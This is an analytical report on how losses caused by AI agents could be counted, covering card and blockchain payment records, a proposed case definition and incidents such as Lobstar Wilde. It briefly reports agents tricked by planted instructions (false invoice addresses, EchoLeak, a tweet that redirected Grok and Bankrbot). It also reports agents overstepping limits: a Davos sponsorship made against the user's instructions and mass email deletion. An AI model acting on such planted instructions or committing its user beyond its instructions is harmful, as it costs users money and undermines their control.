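# Counting the money lost through AI agents, and why most of it goes unrecorded

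## How AI agents come to spend money, and who keeps records of it

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions as well as give answers. It can fill a shopping basket, book a flight, pay an invoice or move money between accounts. Sometimes it orders the wrong item, pays the wrong party, or obeys an instruction that a criminal has planted on a web page. An agent-caused loss is money that someone loses because of what an agent did while acting for its user or operator. Counting these losses means working with the records of banks, shops, card networks and blockchains, and most of those records took their present form before software could decide to buy anything.

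Descriptions of AI agents broadly agree. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, describe systems that interpret a user's objective, break it into tasks and deal with digital services with limited human input. However, Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that the field has no single agreed definition of an agent and that the word covers a wide range of autonomy and ownership arrangements. Some agents ask before every purchase, while others pay without asking. A count that includes only agents that pay without asking will be smaller than one that includes both kinds, and a count that also includes trading bots that follow fixed rules and use no AI model could be much larger.

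### Three routes to spending power

An agent can access money through a card credential registered for agent use, the customer's own login to a bank or shop, or a blockchain wallet. The route largely determines what the records show.

A registered card credential is a token, a stand-in number that the card network links to the customer's real card. The agent pays with the token and never handles the real card number. Mastercard's version, called an agentic token, adapts the kind already used in contactless phone payments. Because someone has to register the credential, the network may be able to tell that an agent is paying.

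When an agent uses the customer's own login, nobody registers anything. The agent opens the shop's website in a browser, signs in as the customer and pays with the card on file, or it signs in to the bank and makes a transfer. To the shop or the bank, this can look like the customer's usual activity. Some retailers and service providers ban agents from their platforms (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*), which gives customers who want to use one anyway a reason to keep quiet.

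Banks also offer more formal access through Britain's Open Banking system, which requires them to let regulated outside firms start payments from a customer's account if the customer consents, according to the UK government's July 2026 consultation on modernising payment services regulation. An agent that pays this way works through a firm whose identity the bank can check. Access to an account does not always include the power to spend from it. For example, OpenAI describes linking bank accounts to ChatGPT as a way to view spending and upcoming payments and get advice on them.

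A blockchain wallet gives an agent the most direct control over money. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) describes agents that hold their own wallets and can swap tokens, lend or pay without a human approving each transaction, though most operators set spending limits and a list of permitted actions. Most of this activity runs on Ethereum and the networks attached to it, and most of it uses stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers aim to keep them at a fixed value such as one dollar.

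Some products combine these routes. In July 2026, the payments company MoonPay launched PayBox, a wallet that users can fill from a bank account or with cryptocurrency and that a Claude or ChatGPT agent can spend from (Fortune, 2026). If an agent wastes money that came from a bank account, the bank's records would probably show only the transfer to the wallet, not what the agent did with the money.

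Businesses, like shoppers, hand money to agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* that 52% of the financial firms and other industry respondents it surveyed were adopting agentic AI, with 29% in pilots and 23% at a more mature stage. These firms use AI mostly in the back office. When an agent there pays a supplier twice, the loss may appear only in the firm's own books.

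### One card payment and the records it leaves

Suppose a customer asks an agent for black running shoes, size 42, for under $90, and pays with ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment tool for agents. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes the first steps. The customer adds a card once. When the agent finds a pair for $84, the customer reviews the item, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. This creates a record of what the customer authorised. The card network then issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date, which the agent uses at the shop's checkout.

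From here the payment proceeds like any other online card sale. The shop sends the token and the amount to its own bank, called the acquirer, which passes the request to the card network. The network matches the token to the real card and forwards the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the customer the card. The issuer checks the account and the risk of fraud, approves or declines the payment, and sends its answer back along the same path, all within seconds. Usually within a few days, the issuer pays the acquirer through the network, and the acquirer credits the shop.

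By then six parties hold a record of one pair of shoes:

| Party | What its record usually contains | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The request to the agent, the order confirmation, the card statement | The steps by which the agent chose |
| Agent's provider | The request, a log of the agent's steps, the approval | Whether the customer later got the money back |
| Shop | Item, price, delivery address, device data, any return | What the customer asked the agent for |
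| Shop's bank | Shop, amount, settlement, any reversal | The item and the request |
| Card network | Shop, amount, token, the issuer's answer, any dispute or fraud report | The item and the request |
| Issuer | Customer, shop, amount, any refund or dispute | The item and the agent's steps |

Now suppose the shoes arrive in size 40. The customer may send them back, and the shop records an ordinary return. Or the customer may dispute the payment with the issuer and obtain a chargeback, the reversal of a card payment after a dispute. The issuer then records a reason for the dispute, and if it classes the payment as fraudulent, it also sends the network a fraud report with a short code for the type of fraud. To establish that the agent caused the loss, somebody would have to compare the original request with the order and the refund. Only the customer, who does not publish statistics, is likely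 to have all three.

Visa executive Jack Forestell told Global News that the company will settle disputes over agent purchases by its usual tests, which are whether the customer meant to buy and whether the shop processed the sale correctly. He said cases would be harder when both did their part but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem", and that Visa was changing its tokens and the data it captures for that reason. According to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide by Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to shops, Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 require an order confirmation to remain available for at least 120 days after processing. The same rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent provider's actions and add no separate procedure for disputes.

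The 120 days are a minimum, and some firms will keep their confirmations for longer. Still, a researcher who counts the past year's losses in January could find that the evidence for the spring is gone.

If the agent had instead signed in to the customer's account at the shop and paid with the saved card, it would have left no agent token and no separate record of approval. The shop, the two banks and the network would each have recorded a normal sale. The Paypers reported in *Mastercard adds AI agent trust services to Agent Pay* that Mastercard has begun US tests of a score that estimates how likely it is that an agent started a given payment, which suggests that the network cannot yet tell for certain.

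### One blockchain transfer

A blockchain is a ledger of transfers, kept in identical copies on many computers. Anyone can read the entire ledger of a large public blockchain. A wallet is essentially a pair of keys. The public key yields an address, a string of characters that works like an account number. Any person or program that has the private key can sign transfers and so spend the funds at that address.

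Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier 500 dollars in a stablecoin, and an attacker has put a false address on the invoice. The agent writes a transaction that names the token, the amount and the address on the invoice, signs it with a private key and sends it to the network. Other computers check that the signature matches the sending address and that the address holds enough to pay. One of them adds the transaction to the next block, a batch of new entries in the shared ledger, and the rest update their copies.

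From that moment anyone can look up both addresses, the token, the amount, the fee and the time, and can follow the coins if the attacker sends them on. This is far more than an outsider can see of a card payment. But the ledger does not contain the invoice, the parties' names or the operator's instructions to the agent. It also does not show whether a person or an agent signed the payment, since a valid signature looks the same in both cases.

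Once an agent has sent money on a blockchain, there is "no undo button", in Wu's words. The computers on the network treat a valid signature as full authority to pay, even if the signer was mistaken or deceived, and no issuer can reverse the transfer. Each block also contains a mathematical fingerprint of the block before it, so if someone altered an old transfer, it would no longer match the later blocks and the other computers would reject the altered version. In practice, the money comes back only if whoever controls the receiving address signs a new transfer.

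The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze coins at a particular address, and an exchange can hold a thief's deposit. These steps sometimes lead to a recovery, but they don't cancel the original transfer. A card customer who loses $84 to an agent's mistake may well get it all back within weeks, whereas the operator of the wallet will probably remain $500 short. A tally of only the money paid out would not show this difference.

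### The roll-out so far

Registered card payments by agents are recent. Mastercard launched its Agent Pay programme in April 2025. In September, it announced a plan to enable all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season, with other countries to follow (Mastercard, 2025). An agent can use an enabled card, but may never do so. According to Chargeflow, Visa said in December 2025 that its partners had completed hundreds of real agent purchases in controlled pilots, a tiny number for a card network.

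Card networks expanded agent payments faster in 2026. In April Visa (2026) reported live agent transactions in the United States and extended its testing programme for banks to Asia Pacific and Latin America. In June Mastercard (2026) launched a version of Agent Pay for agents that buy services from one another at high speed, often for very small amounts. On 2 July Visa (2026) announced live purchases in Europe, where agents had previously bought only from controlled test storefronts. More than 30 European issuers took part, and the independent shops included lastminute.com and Frasers. Visa named the banks and some of the shops but did not report the number or value of the purchases.

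ChatGPT Wallet followed on 13 November. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) names American Express, Mastercard and Visa as partners. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro can use the wallet, and every purchase requires a security check. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within spending or category limits they set beforehand. Nobody would then check details such as shoe size before the agent paid.

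Volumes remain small. On Mastercard's earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, its chief executive, Michael Miebach, spoke of "early days" and said the numbers were rising each week but were not yet significant overall, according to *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* in The Paypers. These dates and remarks cover only registered card payments. Agents that use a customer's login had no launch date, and no company can report how much they spend.

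### Where someone would look for a trend

A regulator, an insurer or a researcher may want to know something quite simple: did agent-caused losses rise this year? Five kinds of record could help with an answer:

- public blockchains, which show every transfer but not its cause
- card and bank fraud data, which banks report to the card networks and to the authorities
- incident databases, public catalogues of AI failures and harms that their editors compile mostly from news and public disclosures
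- company disclosures, such as reports to investors and notices that the law requires
- insurance claims, which insurers mostly keep to themselves

No official body appears to publish annual totals for losses caused by AI agents. Authorities do publish totals for payment fraud. A typical example is the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026), which gives the value of fraudulent payments reported by Irish providers as €179.04 million in 2025, up from €140.80 million in 2024. A rise of that size in a national total could hide any trend in agent losses. Some agent losses also don't involve fraud, as when an agent buys the wrong shoes without anyone having cheated.

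Most authorities also do not collect the data they would need to build such a series. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Only 24% gathered data on how far the industry had adopted AI, and 43% had no plans to start within two years, according to PYMNTS's *Global Watchdogs Struggle to Track Risks From Advanced AI in Finance* (2026). It is much easier to ask firms about adoption than about losses, so an official count of agent-caused losses is probably some years away in most countries.

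## Deciding what counts as a loss caused by an agent

Adding up the losses caused by agents first requires deciding which cases to count and how much loss to assign to each. These decisions can change the total far more than a year of real growth in losses would. The eight cases below are invented, but several resemble real events.

| Case | Amount |
|---|---|
| A shopping agent orders shoes in the wrong size, and the shop refunds the customer | $84 |
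| An agent pays a stablecoin invoice on which an attacker has put a false address | $500 |
| A customer service agent refunds a buyer who had no right to a refund | $200 |
| An agent deletes a firm's files, and the firm pays a contractor to restore them | $2,500 |
| An agent agrees to a sponsorship that its user cannot afford and never pays for | $31,000 |
| A criminal clones a manager's voice with AI and gets an employee to wire money | $20,000 |
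| An investor buys shares on a chatbot's advice, and they lose value | $3,000 |
| Researchers trick an agent into emptying a test account that holds no real money | $1,000,000 |

All eight add up to $1,057,284. A strict counter could defend a total of $200 from the same list.

### The part the AI played

In the cases of the shoes, the refund, the files and the sponsorship, an agent made a mistake that nobody had led it into. In the invoice case, an attacker tricked the agent. All five could count as losses caused by an agent. The cloned voice is AI-enabled fraud, because a criminal used AI as a tool against a victim. The investor took a chatbot's advice but bought the shares without an agent.

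Criminals also run agents, for example to talk to hundreds of victims at once, and those victims lose money because of what an agent does. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, sort such harm by what the agent's operator wanted. They call harm intentional if the operator deployed the agent to cause it, and unintentional if the operator did not seek it, whether the agent misread its goal, the operator set it up badly or someone else's content redirected it. A count limited to unintentional harm includes losses from tricked agents but not from scam agents, so a surge in AI scams would not be counted as a rise in shopping mistakes.

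A stolen password complicates this, because a thief can sign in as an agent's honest owner and tell the agent to pay. It makes more sense to class this as account theft than as a tricked agent, because the thief has taken the owner's place.

When a user approves a payment, it is harder to separate the agent's action from its advice. Suppose a ChatGPT Wallet customer asks for size 42 and the agent orders size 40. The mistake is the agent's alone if the summary the customer approved showed size 42, but the customer missed it too if the summary showed size 40. A workable rule is to count the loss whenever the agent made the payment, and to record whether a person approved it. A count that left out approved payments would jump when providers dropped the approval step, even if agents made no more mistakes than before.

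Without the cloned voice and the shares, the total falls to $1,034,284.

### What the FBI's AI figure measures

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 22,364 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025 with the descriptor "AI Related", with losses of $893,346,472. That is about 4% of the $20.877 billion in losses that people reported to the center that year. The AI-related figure is easy to mistake for a total of losses caused by agents.

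A complaint starts with a form on the center's website. The FBI advises victims to keep receipts, payment details and information about the criminals, such as their bank accounts and email addresses. Analysts review complaints as appropriate and add details such as a crime type and an adjusted loss. Each complaint gets only one crime type, such as investment fraud, and can then receive descriptors, which relate to the medium or tool behind the crime. The definition of the AI descriptor is "Information reported contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)."

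The figure therefore depends on what victims noticed and thought to mention. An employee who wires money on the instructions of a cloned voice, and never suspects the voice is fake, will not mention AI. Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the more than $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* goes further, suggesting that most victims cannot recognise it. The gap between the two totals does not by itself show that victims missed AI, since many of the other scams may not have used it. The descriptor could also count scams that involved no AI. Someone who invested in a fake company that promised profits from AI trading would probably mention AI, whether or not the criminals used any.

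The report's section on AI covers only criminals who use it, with cloned voices, fake profiles, scripted romances and videos of celebrities. A customer whose agent bought the wrong shoes has no criminal to report. If that customer complained anyway, the case might go under "Other", a category that includes civil matters. In 2025, 504 complaints in that category had the AI descriptor, with losses of $11.75 million, but the FBI does not break them down further. A complaint about a tricked agent might go under phishing. So the $893 million may include some agent-caused losses, but outsiders cannot separate them.

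There is also no earlier figure to compare it with, because the FBI broke out AI-related complaints for the first time in this report, as PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes. If the 2026 figure is higher, the cause could be more AI-enabled fraud or more victims suspecting that AI was involved.

### Realised losses, before and after refunds

The test account in the list cost nobody anything. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, separates AI incidents, in which harm occurred, from AI hazards, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Its list of harms does not mention financial loss as such, and the closest entry is harm to property.

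Specialists do not always separate incidents from hazards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses EchoLeak as its case study of an incident. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let an attacker extract confidential data with hidden instructions in an email. Researchers found the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. On those facts, it better fits the OECD's definition of a hazard. Demonstrations like this help show what could go wrong, but their dollar values are largely arbitrary because a researcher can put any balance in a test account. Without the $1 million test, the total is $34,284.

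Refunds matter less in this list, but they could matter a great deal in a real one. The shoe buyer lost $84 gross and nothing net. The total net loss is $34,200.

Anyone counting net losses also has to decide whose losses to count. American Express said it would protect eligible cardholders from charges related to "AI agent error", according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*. If a customer's agent books a non-refundable hotel room for the wrong week and American Express covers the charge, the customer loses nothing, but American Express loses the price of the room. A refund from whoever received the money cancels the loss, whereas a payment from an issuer, an insurer or the agent's provider only moves it to the payer. Researchers who surveyed only customers would therefore miss the losses that these companies covered.

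Net figures also need a fixed date. Refunds can take weeks or months, so in January a loss from December will usually look worse than one from the previous spring. Measuring every case 180 days after the loss avoids this, but delays the count by half a year.

### Obligations, repairs and other losses without a payment

The sponsorship in the list resembles a real case. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article from that March, describes how Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent one evening in January to arrange a speech for him at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent looked for people connected with the event, texted them and negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland. By morning it had agreed, against his instructions, to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship.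 When Heyneman told the organisers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

Someone counting losses could record this case as $31,000, $4,600 or nothing. The $31,000 was an obligation, and nothing in the article indicates that Heyneman ever paid it. He did pay €4,000 ($4,600), but it was for entry to an event he wanted to attend, so he might have paid something similar without an agent. The article doesn't show how much of it, if any, he spent only because of the agent.

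Obligations are still worth recording, because some later turn into payments and others end in a settlement or a cancellation fee. But we would count the same loss twice if we added an obligation to the total when the agent agreed to it and then added the payment when it fell due. It is safer to list the obligation separately and count the money when someone pays it.

Some agents do damage without making any payment. Summer Yue, a researcher at Meta's AI lab, asked an agent to organise her email and it began deleting messages by the thousands, according to the same article. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that changed a user's computer until it no longer worked. The loss from such accidents is mostly somebody's time. Few people put a monetary value on that time, and those who do may use very different hourly rates.

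The FBI faces a similar problem with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It normally leaves lost business, time, wages, files, equipment and the fees of outside repair firms out of its loss figure. In 2025 it recorded 3,611 complaints and $32.3 million in losses, or just under $9,000 per complaint. The FBI calls its loss figure artificially low, partly because some victims report no amount.

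Mistaken refunds are simpler to value but easy to overlook. When a firm's customer service agent refunds $200 to someone who had no right to it, the firm loses $200, just as it would if the agent overpaid a supplier by that amount. But the customer has no reason to complain, and a search through purchases will not find the refund.

A count of money only, without the unpaid sponsorship and the $2,500 repair, comes to $700.

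### Whether a person would have lost the money too

Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets an agent pay his parking tickets, told the Times that human employees make mistakes too. An accounts clerk might well have paid the invoice with the false address. A count that excludes losses that a person would also have caused would leave out the $500 and include only the $200 refund.

Nobody can say what a clerk would have done with one particular invoice, so the comparison works better for large numbers of similar tasks. Suppose a firm's staff used to pay 20 of every 10,000 invoices twice, and its agent pays 30 twice. The agent causes 30 losses, 10 more than the staff would have. If the agent pays only 12 twice, it still causes 12 losses, but the firm is better off with it. The total shows how much money agents lose, and the difference shows whether using them was a bad idea. Calculating the difference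 requires an error rate from before the firm had the agent, which many firms have probably never measured.

Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, uses a different comparison. He simulated shops whose payment systems sometimes delayed, lost or duplicated messages, and ran simple programs in the role of the agent. For each loss he replayed the same order with every message repaired, then replayed it again with the best program available that had no inside information. The loss then splits exactly into three parts:

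- the infrastructure effect, which is the program's actual loss minus its loss with all messages repaired
- the policy differential, which is the program's loss with all messages repaired minus the best program's loss under the same conditions
- the residual, which is what even the best program loses with all messages repaired

In one run, a customer had paid for a $24.99 order, but the message confirming the payment never reached the payment processor. The program checked repeatedly, saw no payment and passed the case on, which left the shop $28.00 worse off. With the messages repaired, the same program handled the order perfectly. The infrastructure effect was therefore $28.00, and the other two parts of the loss were zero.

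Sharma also tried a method that could change only the agent's steps. It blamed the agent for the whole $28.00 because the agent had not shipped the goods at once, although the agent had no evidence of payment yet. He then built 545 test cases with known causes, 365 of them infrastructure faults. The method blamed the agent for all 365, attributing to it $114,383.40 in losses it had not caused. Sharma points out that this follows from the method's design, which cannot attribute a loss to anything else. An investigator who reads only the agent's log could make the same mistake.

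A part of the three-way split can be negative. One program shipped goods at the first sign of payment, and lost messages saved it money on balance because some of them were misleading signs of payment. Sharma used fixed-rule programs without language models, and he warns that his percentages describe the simulation, not real payment systems. The split also requires an exact replay, which real banks and shops can rarely provide.

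It seems best for a basic count to include every loss that an agent's action caused, and to compare agents with people in a separate calculation. Otherwise the total would depend on a guess about what a person would have done in each case.

### Evidence that the agent did it

Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of information an investigator needs to find the cause of an incident: activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used. The table applies their list to a payment and adds the record of the loss itself, which they do not cover.

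| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | What the agent was supposed to do | User, agent's provider |
| The developer's standing instructions and the model version | Whether the product's design contributed | Agent's provider |
| Web pages, emails and invoices that the agent read | Whether someone planted an instruction or false details | Agent's provider, sometimes the user |
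| The agent's actions, with times and session identifiers | Whether an agent made this payment | Agent's provider, or an operator that runs its own agent |
| Permissions, linked accounts and spending limits | What the agent could do without asking | User, agent's provider |
| Tool errors and details such as the contents of the basket | Whether a shop's or bank's system failed | Shop, bank, sometimes the agent's provider |
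| Payment and refund records | How much money left and how much came back | User, bank, shop, or anyone if the payment is on-chain |

A firm that builds its own agent often rents the model from another company. That company sees the text that goes in and out of the model but not what the agent does with it, and the victim sees only the damage. Chocron and colleagues illustrate the problem with a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face was investigating the attack while OpenAI was separately looking into odd activity in one of its own tests. It became clear that OpenAI's agent was responsible only when the two investigations connected, whereas most people who lose a sum as small as $84 will not investigate at all.

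Under one proposal for finding an agent's owner, an authority would put a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then ask the model company to search its logs for that phrase within a short period. This could help while the agent is still active, but it would help little when someone discovers a loss on last month's statement.

AI companies also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. An honest mistake in buying a pair of shoes violates no policy, so the log could be deleted after 30 days. Visa's rules protect the order confirmation for 120 days, about three months longer. The paper suggests storing logs for longer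 when agents help with financial decisions or can buy things.

Even a log that survives has limits. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposal for collecting evidence from AI agents, points out that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered the entries but not that it contains everything. It also warns against treating an agent's stated reason for an action as proof of the cause. Ezell and colleagues consider a model's written reasoning useful but note that it does not always match the process that produced the action. Uncertainty about the cause is a less serious problem for counting losses, because the investigator needs to know that the agent paid the wrong party but can often do without knowing why.

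### Other explanations for the same loss

Before blaming the agent, an investigator should consider other explanations. The user may have asked for the wrong thing, which the original instruction would show. A thief may have been using the account, in which case the logins may have unusual times, devices or locations. A user who regrets a purchase may blame an agent that had nothing to do with it, just as banks face false claims in card disputes. This is more likely if the provider's log has no agent session at the time of the payment. Someone could also stage a loss for publicity, so the investigator should check whether the payer and the recipient are connected.

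The Davos story only partly fits this list. Andrew Lee, whose company makes the agent Heyneman used, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user gives conflicting instructions. An example would be telling the agent to secure a speaking slot by any means and also to spend nothing. The Times reports that the deal went against Heyneman's instructions but does not quote them, so a reader cannot rule out user error.

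The article also cites no contract, message or log. An earlier interview with Heyneman, *An entrepreneur's 13 hours in Davos jail* (Hoffman, 2026), does not mention the agent's deal, but that proves little because the interview was about his detention by Swiss police over a homemade device he had left unattended. He mentions paying €1,800 for a roundtable, which may be part of the nearly €4,000 in the later article. He denied that the detention was a publicity stunt, and Hoffman had seen a police document confirming that he was detained. Nothing suggests that he made up the sponsorship, but the public evidence for it is weaker than for the detention. A careful counter would record the sponsorship as reported but unconfirmed.

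### A case definition

The definition below separates the kinds of loss, so someone who disagrees with one choice can recalculate the total. For the eight invented cases, it gives a gross loss of $784 and a net loss of $700, with the $31,000 obligation and the $2,500 repair listed separately.

An agent-caused loss is money, or an asset with a market price, that a real person or organisation lost because of an action an AI agent took for a user or operator who did not intend the loss. It counts whether the agent erred or was tricked, and whether or not a person approved the action. The count excludes fraud in which a criminal used AI as a tool or took over the user's account, payments that people made themselves on AI advice, losses from an agent that correctly followed a mistaken instruction, and tests in which no real party lost anything. Each entry gives the gross loss, the net loss after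 180 days and who bore it, and lists unpaid obligations, repair costs and lost data separately, outside the total. A case is classed as confirmed if the instruction, the agent's log and the payment record agree, and as reported if it rests only on the account of someone involved.

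## Tracing agent losses on public blockchains

Public blockchains are a good place to try out this definition, because anyone can look up a transfer without asking a bank for its records. The work has five steps:

1. find the transfer
2. work out who controls the two addresses
3. put a value on what moved
4. follow what the recipient did with it
5. establish why the agent sent it

The ledger is enough for the first step if the investigator knows roughly where to look. It also covers most of the fourth. For the third, it gives the exact amount but not always a realistic price. Identifying owners and causes nearly always requires outside evidence.

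All five steps matter in the case of Lobstar Wilde, an agent that on 22 February 2026 sent a stranger about 52.4 million tokens instead of about $310 worth. Reports valued the tokens at between $250,000 and $450,000, but the recipient sold them for about $40,000.

### Finding the transfer and the people behind it

SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* describes the background. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, built the agent with OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents. He gave it an X account and a wallet with $50,000 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created LOBSTAR, a memecoin, and sent the wallet 5% of the supply. A memecoin is a token whose price depends almost entirely on how much attention it gets. The wallet also earned fees when people traded LOBSTAR.

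The agent began giving small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked for money on X. One of them, using the name Treasure David, asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus and included his wallet address. Anyone can enter that address in a block explorer, a website for searching a blockchain, and see the transfer. ChainCatcher gives the exact number of tokens as 52,439,283. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* dates the transfer to 23 February, perhaps because of a time-zone difference. The block's timestamp would also settle the date.

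The transfer would have been much harder to find if nobody had posted about it. An investigator could search for wallets that suddenly sent away everything they held, but most of the results would probably be thefts or people moving to a new wallet.

The second step was also unusually easy because both addresses were public. But the ledger does not show Treasure David's real name, and CryptoRank points out that he could be another agent.

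When nobody posts an address, forensic firms look for groups of addresses that seem to have one owner. For example, a single Bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses. Each address needs its own key, so one person probably controls them all. If the firm can identify the owner of one address in the group, it can attribute the rest to the same owner.

*Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) describes a study that tested data from Chainalysis, one of the largest of these firms, against known addresses of three illegal services. Chainalysis had identified 95% of Wall Street Market's addresses and 79% of Hansa Market's, but only 25% of those of BestMixer, a service for hiding where money came from. Its false positive rate was at most 0.15%. Such a firm is therefore very likely right when it names an address's owner, but an unnamed address could belong to anyone.

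### What the tokens were worth

The paper value of a holding is the number of tokens multiplied by the current price. SolanaFloor's figure of $441,000 implies a price of about 0.84 cents per token. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) gives roughly $250,000, or about 0.48 cents per token. According to ForkLog, the agent posted that it had given away a quarter of a million dollars. Memecoin prices change quickly, so these figures may be based on prices from different times.

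But nobody could have sold 52 million tokens at once for any of these prices. LOBSTAR traded on PumpSwap, an exchange where people trade with a shared pool of two currencies. The pool sets its price with a formula that, apart from fees, keeps the amount of one currency multiplied by the amount of the other the same after each trade.

Suppose a pool holds $150,000 worth of SOL and 30 million tokens, so a token costs half a cent. The product of the two amounts is 4.5 trillion. Someone who owns 50 million tokens has $250,000 worth at that price. If they sell everything, the pool will hold 80 million tokens, and 4.5 trillion divided by 80 million leaves $56,250 worth of SOL. The seller gets the other $93,750, and the price drops by 86%.

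The real pool was similar in size. CryptoRank puts its liquidity, the total value available for trading, at $300,000, less than the $441,000 the tokens were supposedly worth. SolanaFloor reports that Treasure David sold them all within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. This is less than half of what the seller in the example receives, possibly because other people were selling LOBSTAR at the same time. As the news spread, the price recovered, and the same tokens were soon worth almost $550,000 on paper.

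| Valuation rule | Result | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner paid for the tokens | About $300, which the agent was supposed to give away anyway | Showing how much of his own money the owner lost |
| What the recipient sold them for | About $40,000 | Adding the case to card and bank losses |
| Paper value at the time of the transfer | $250,000 to $450,000 | Judging how large a mistake the agent was able to make |
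| Paper value after the price rise | Almost $550,000 | Very little, since the mistake itself drove much of the rise |
| Change in the value of the whole wallet | A gain of more than $250,000 | Judging whether the experiment as a whole made money |

Of these measures, the recipient's proceeds are the best to use in a total of losses. They come to about $39,700, excluding the $310 that the agent was supposed to give. The tokens count as a loss even though they had been a gift, just as someone who loses an inherited ring has lost what it would sell for.

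Under this rule, the result depends on how well the recipient sells, and some recipients never sell. A more consistent method would be to calculate what the tokens would have fetched in the pool just before the transfer. The pool's contents are on-chain, so anyone could repeat the calculation.

The gain in the last row comes from *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a post the developer published under the name pashpashpash. Pash writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, up from $50,000 three days before, and that the attention brought the lost money back through trading fees. Other traders paid those fees. No one has reported that Treasure David returned any of the money, so the net loss is also about $39,700.

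### Whether someone staged the gift

Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The agent's wallet profited from the attention, and SolanaFloor counts about $42 million of LOBSTAR trading within 24 hours. Whether the mistake was genuine matters a lot for a count of losses, since a transfer between two wallets with the same owner causes no loss. Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, argues that it does not matter because agents with no limit on transaction size could fail this way regardless, which is reasonable as a warning to developers.

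An investigator could check who first put funds into Treasure David's address, whether any of the $40,000 later reached an address connected with Pash, and whether connected addresses bought LOBSTAR shortly before the transfer. The trail usually ends when money enters an exchange, because the exchange mixes its customers' deposits and only the exchange's records show who withdrew what.

A connection would be strong evidence of staging, but the lack of one would prove less, because anyone can create a new address for free and fund it through an exchange. So far, motive is the only reason to suspect staging.

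### Why the agent sent everything

According to Pash, the trouble began when a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit and the AI model's provider rejected all further requests. OpenClaw normally tells an agent to save important facts to disk before the software shortens a long conversation, but the crash prevented this. Pash started a new session, in which the agent read its old conversations and resumed giving away tokens, but it had no note of the 5% of the LOBSTAR supply it already owned. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, and sent the whole balance as if all of it came from that purchase.

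ChainCatcher also gives a different explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but got the number of decimal places wrong. The ledger provides a way to test this. By all accounts, the transfer emptied the wallet of LOBSTAR, which would be a coincidence if the agent had misplaced a decimal point but would always happen if it had mistaken its balance for its purchase. The 52,439 figure is also the number of tokens actually sent without its last three digits, so someone may have calculated it from the actual number afterwards.

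This makes Pash's explanation more likely than a decimal error but does not confirm it. Pash could have sent the full balance himself, and the ledger would look the same. The session logs would be better evidence, but no one has independently confirmed his post's description of them. The transfer is therefore certain, but the agent's part in it belongs in the "reported" class.

Professional investigators face the same limit. Merkle Science's *Hack Track* follows money stolen from hundreds of wallets, most four to eight years old, across several blockchains. The firm ruled out some explanations but could not confirm how the thief gained access.

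### Two tricked agents and a hacked control panel

On 4 May 2026, someone tricked two agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into sending 3 billion DRB tokens to an outsider. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, and Bankrbot makes crypto transactions for people who message it on X. The tokens came from a wallet assigned to Grok on Base, a network attached to Ethereum.

CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* connects the transfer on the ledger to posts on X that explain it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker's profile disappeared within minutes. The record of the payment is permanent, but much of the evidence for its cause is on websites where people can delete it. In this case, enough evidence survived to explain the transfer, and Bankr, the company behind Bankrbot, agrees that the agents were tricked.

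The owner of the money is less clear. Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its bot. Its founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet and that whoever controlled the X account controlled the money. So xAI may have lost tokens it had never handled.

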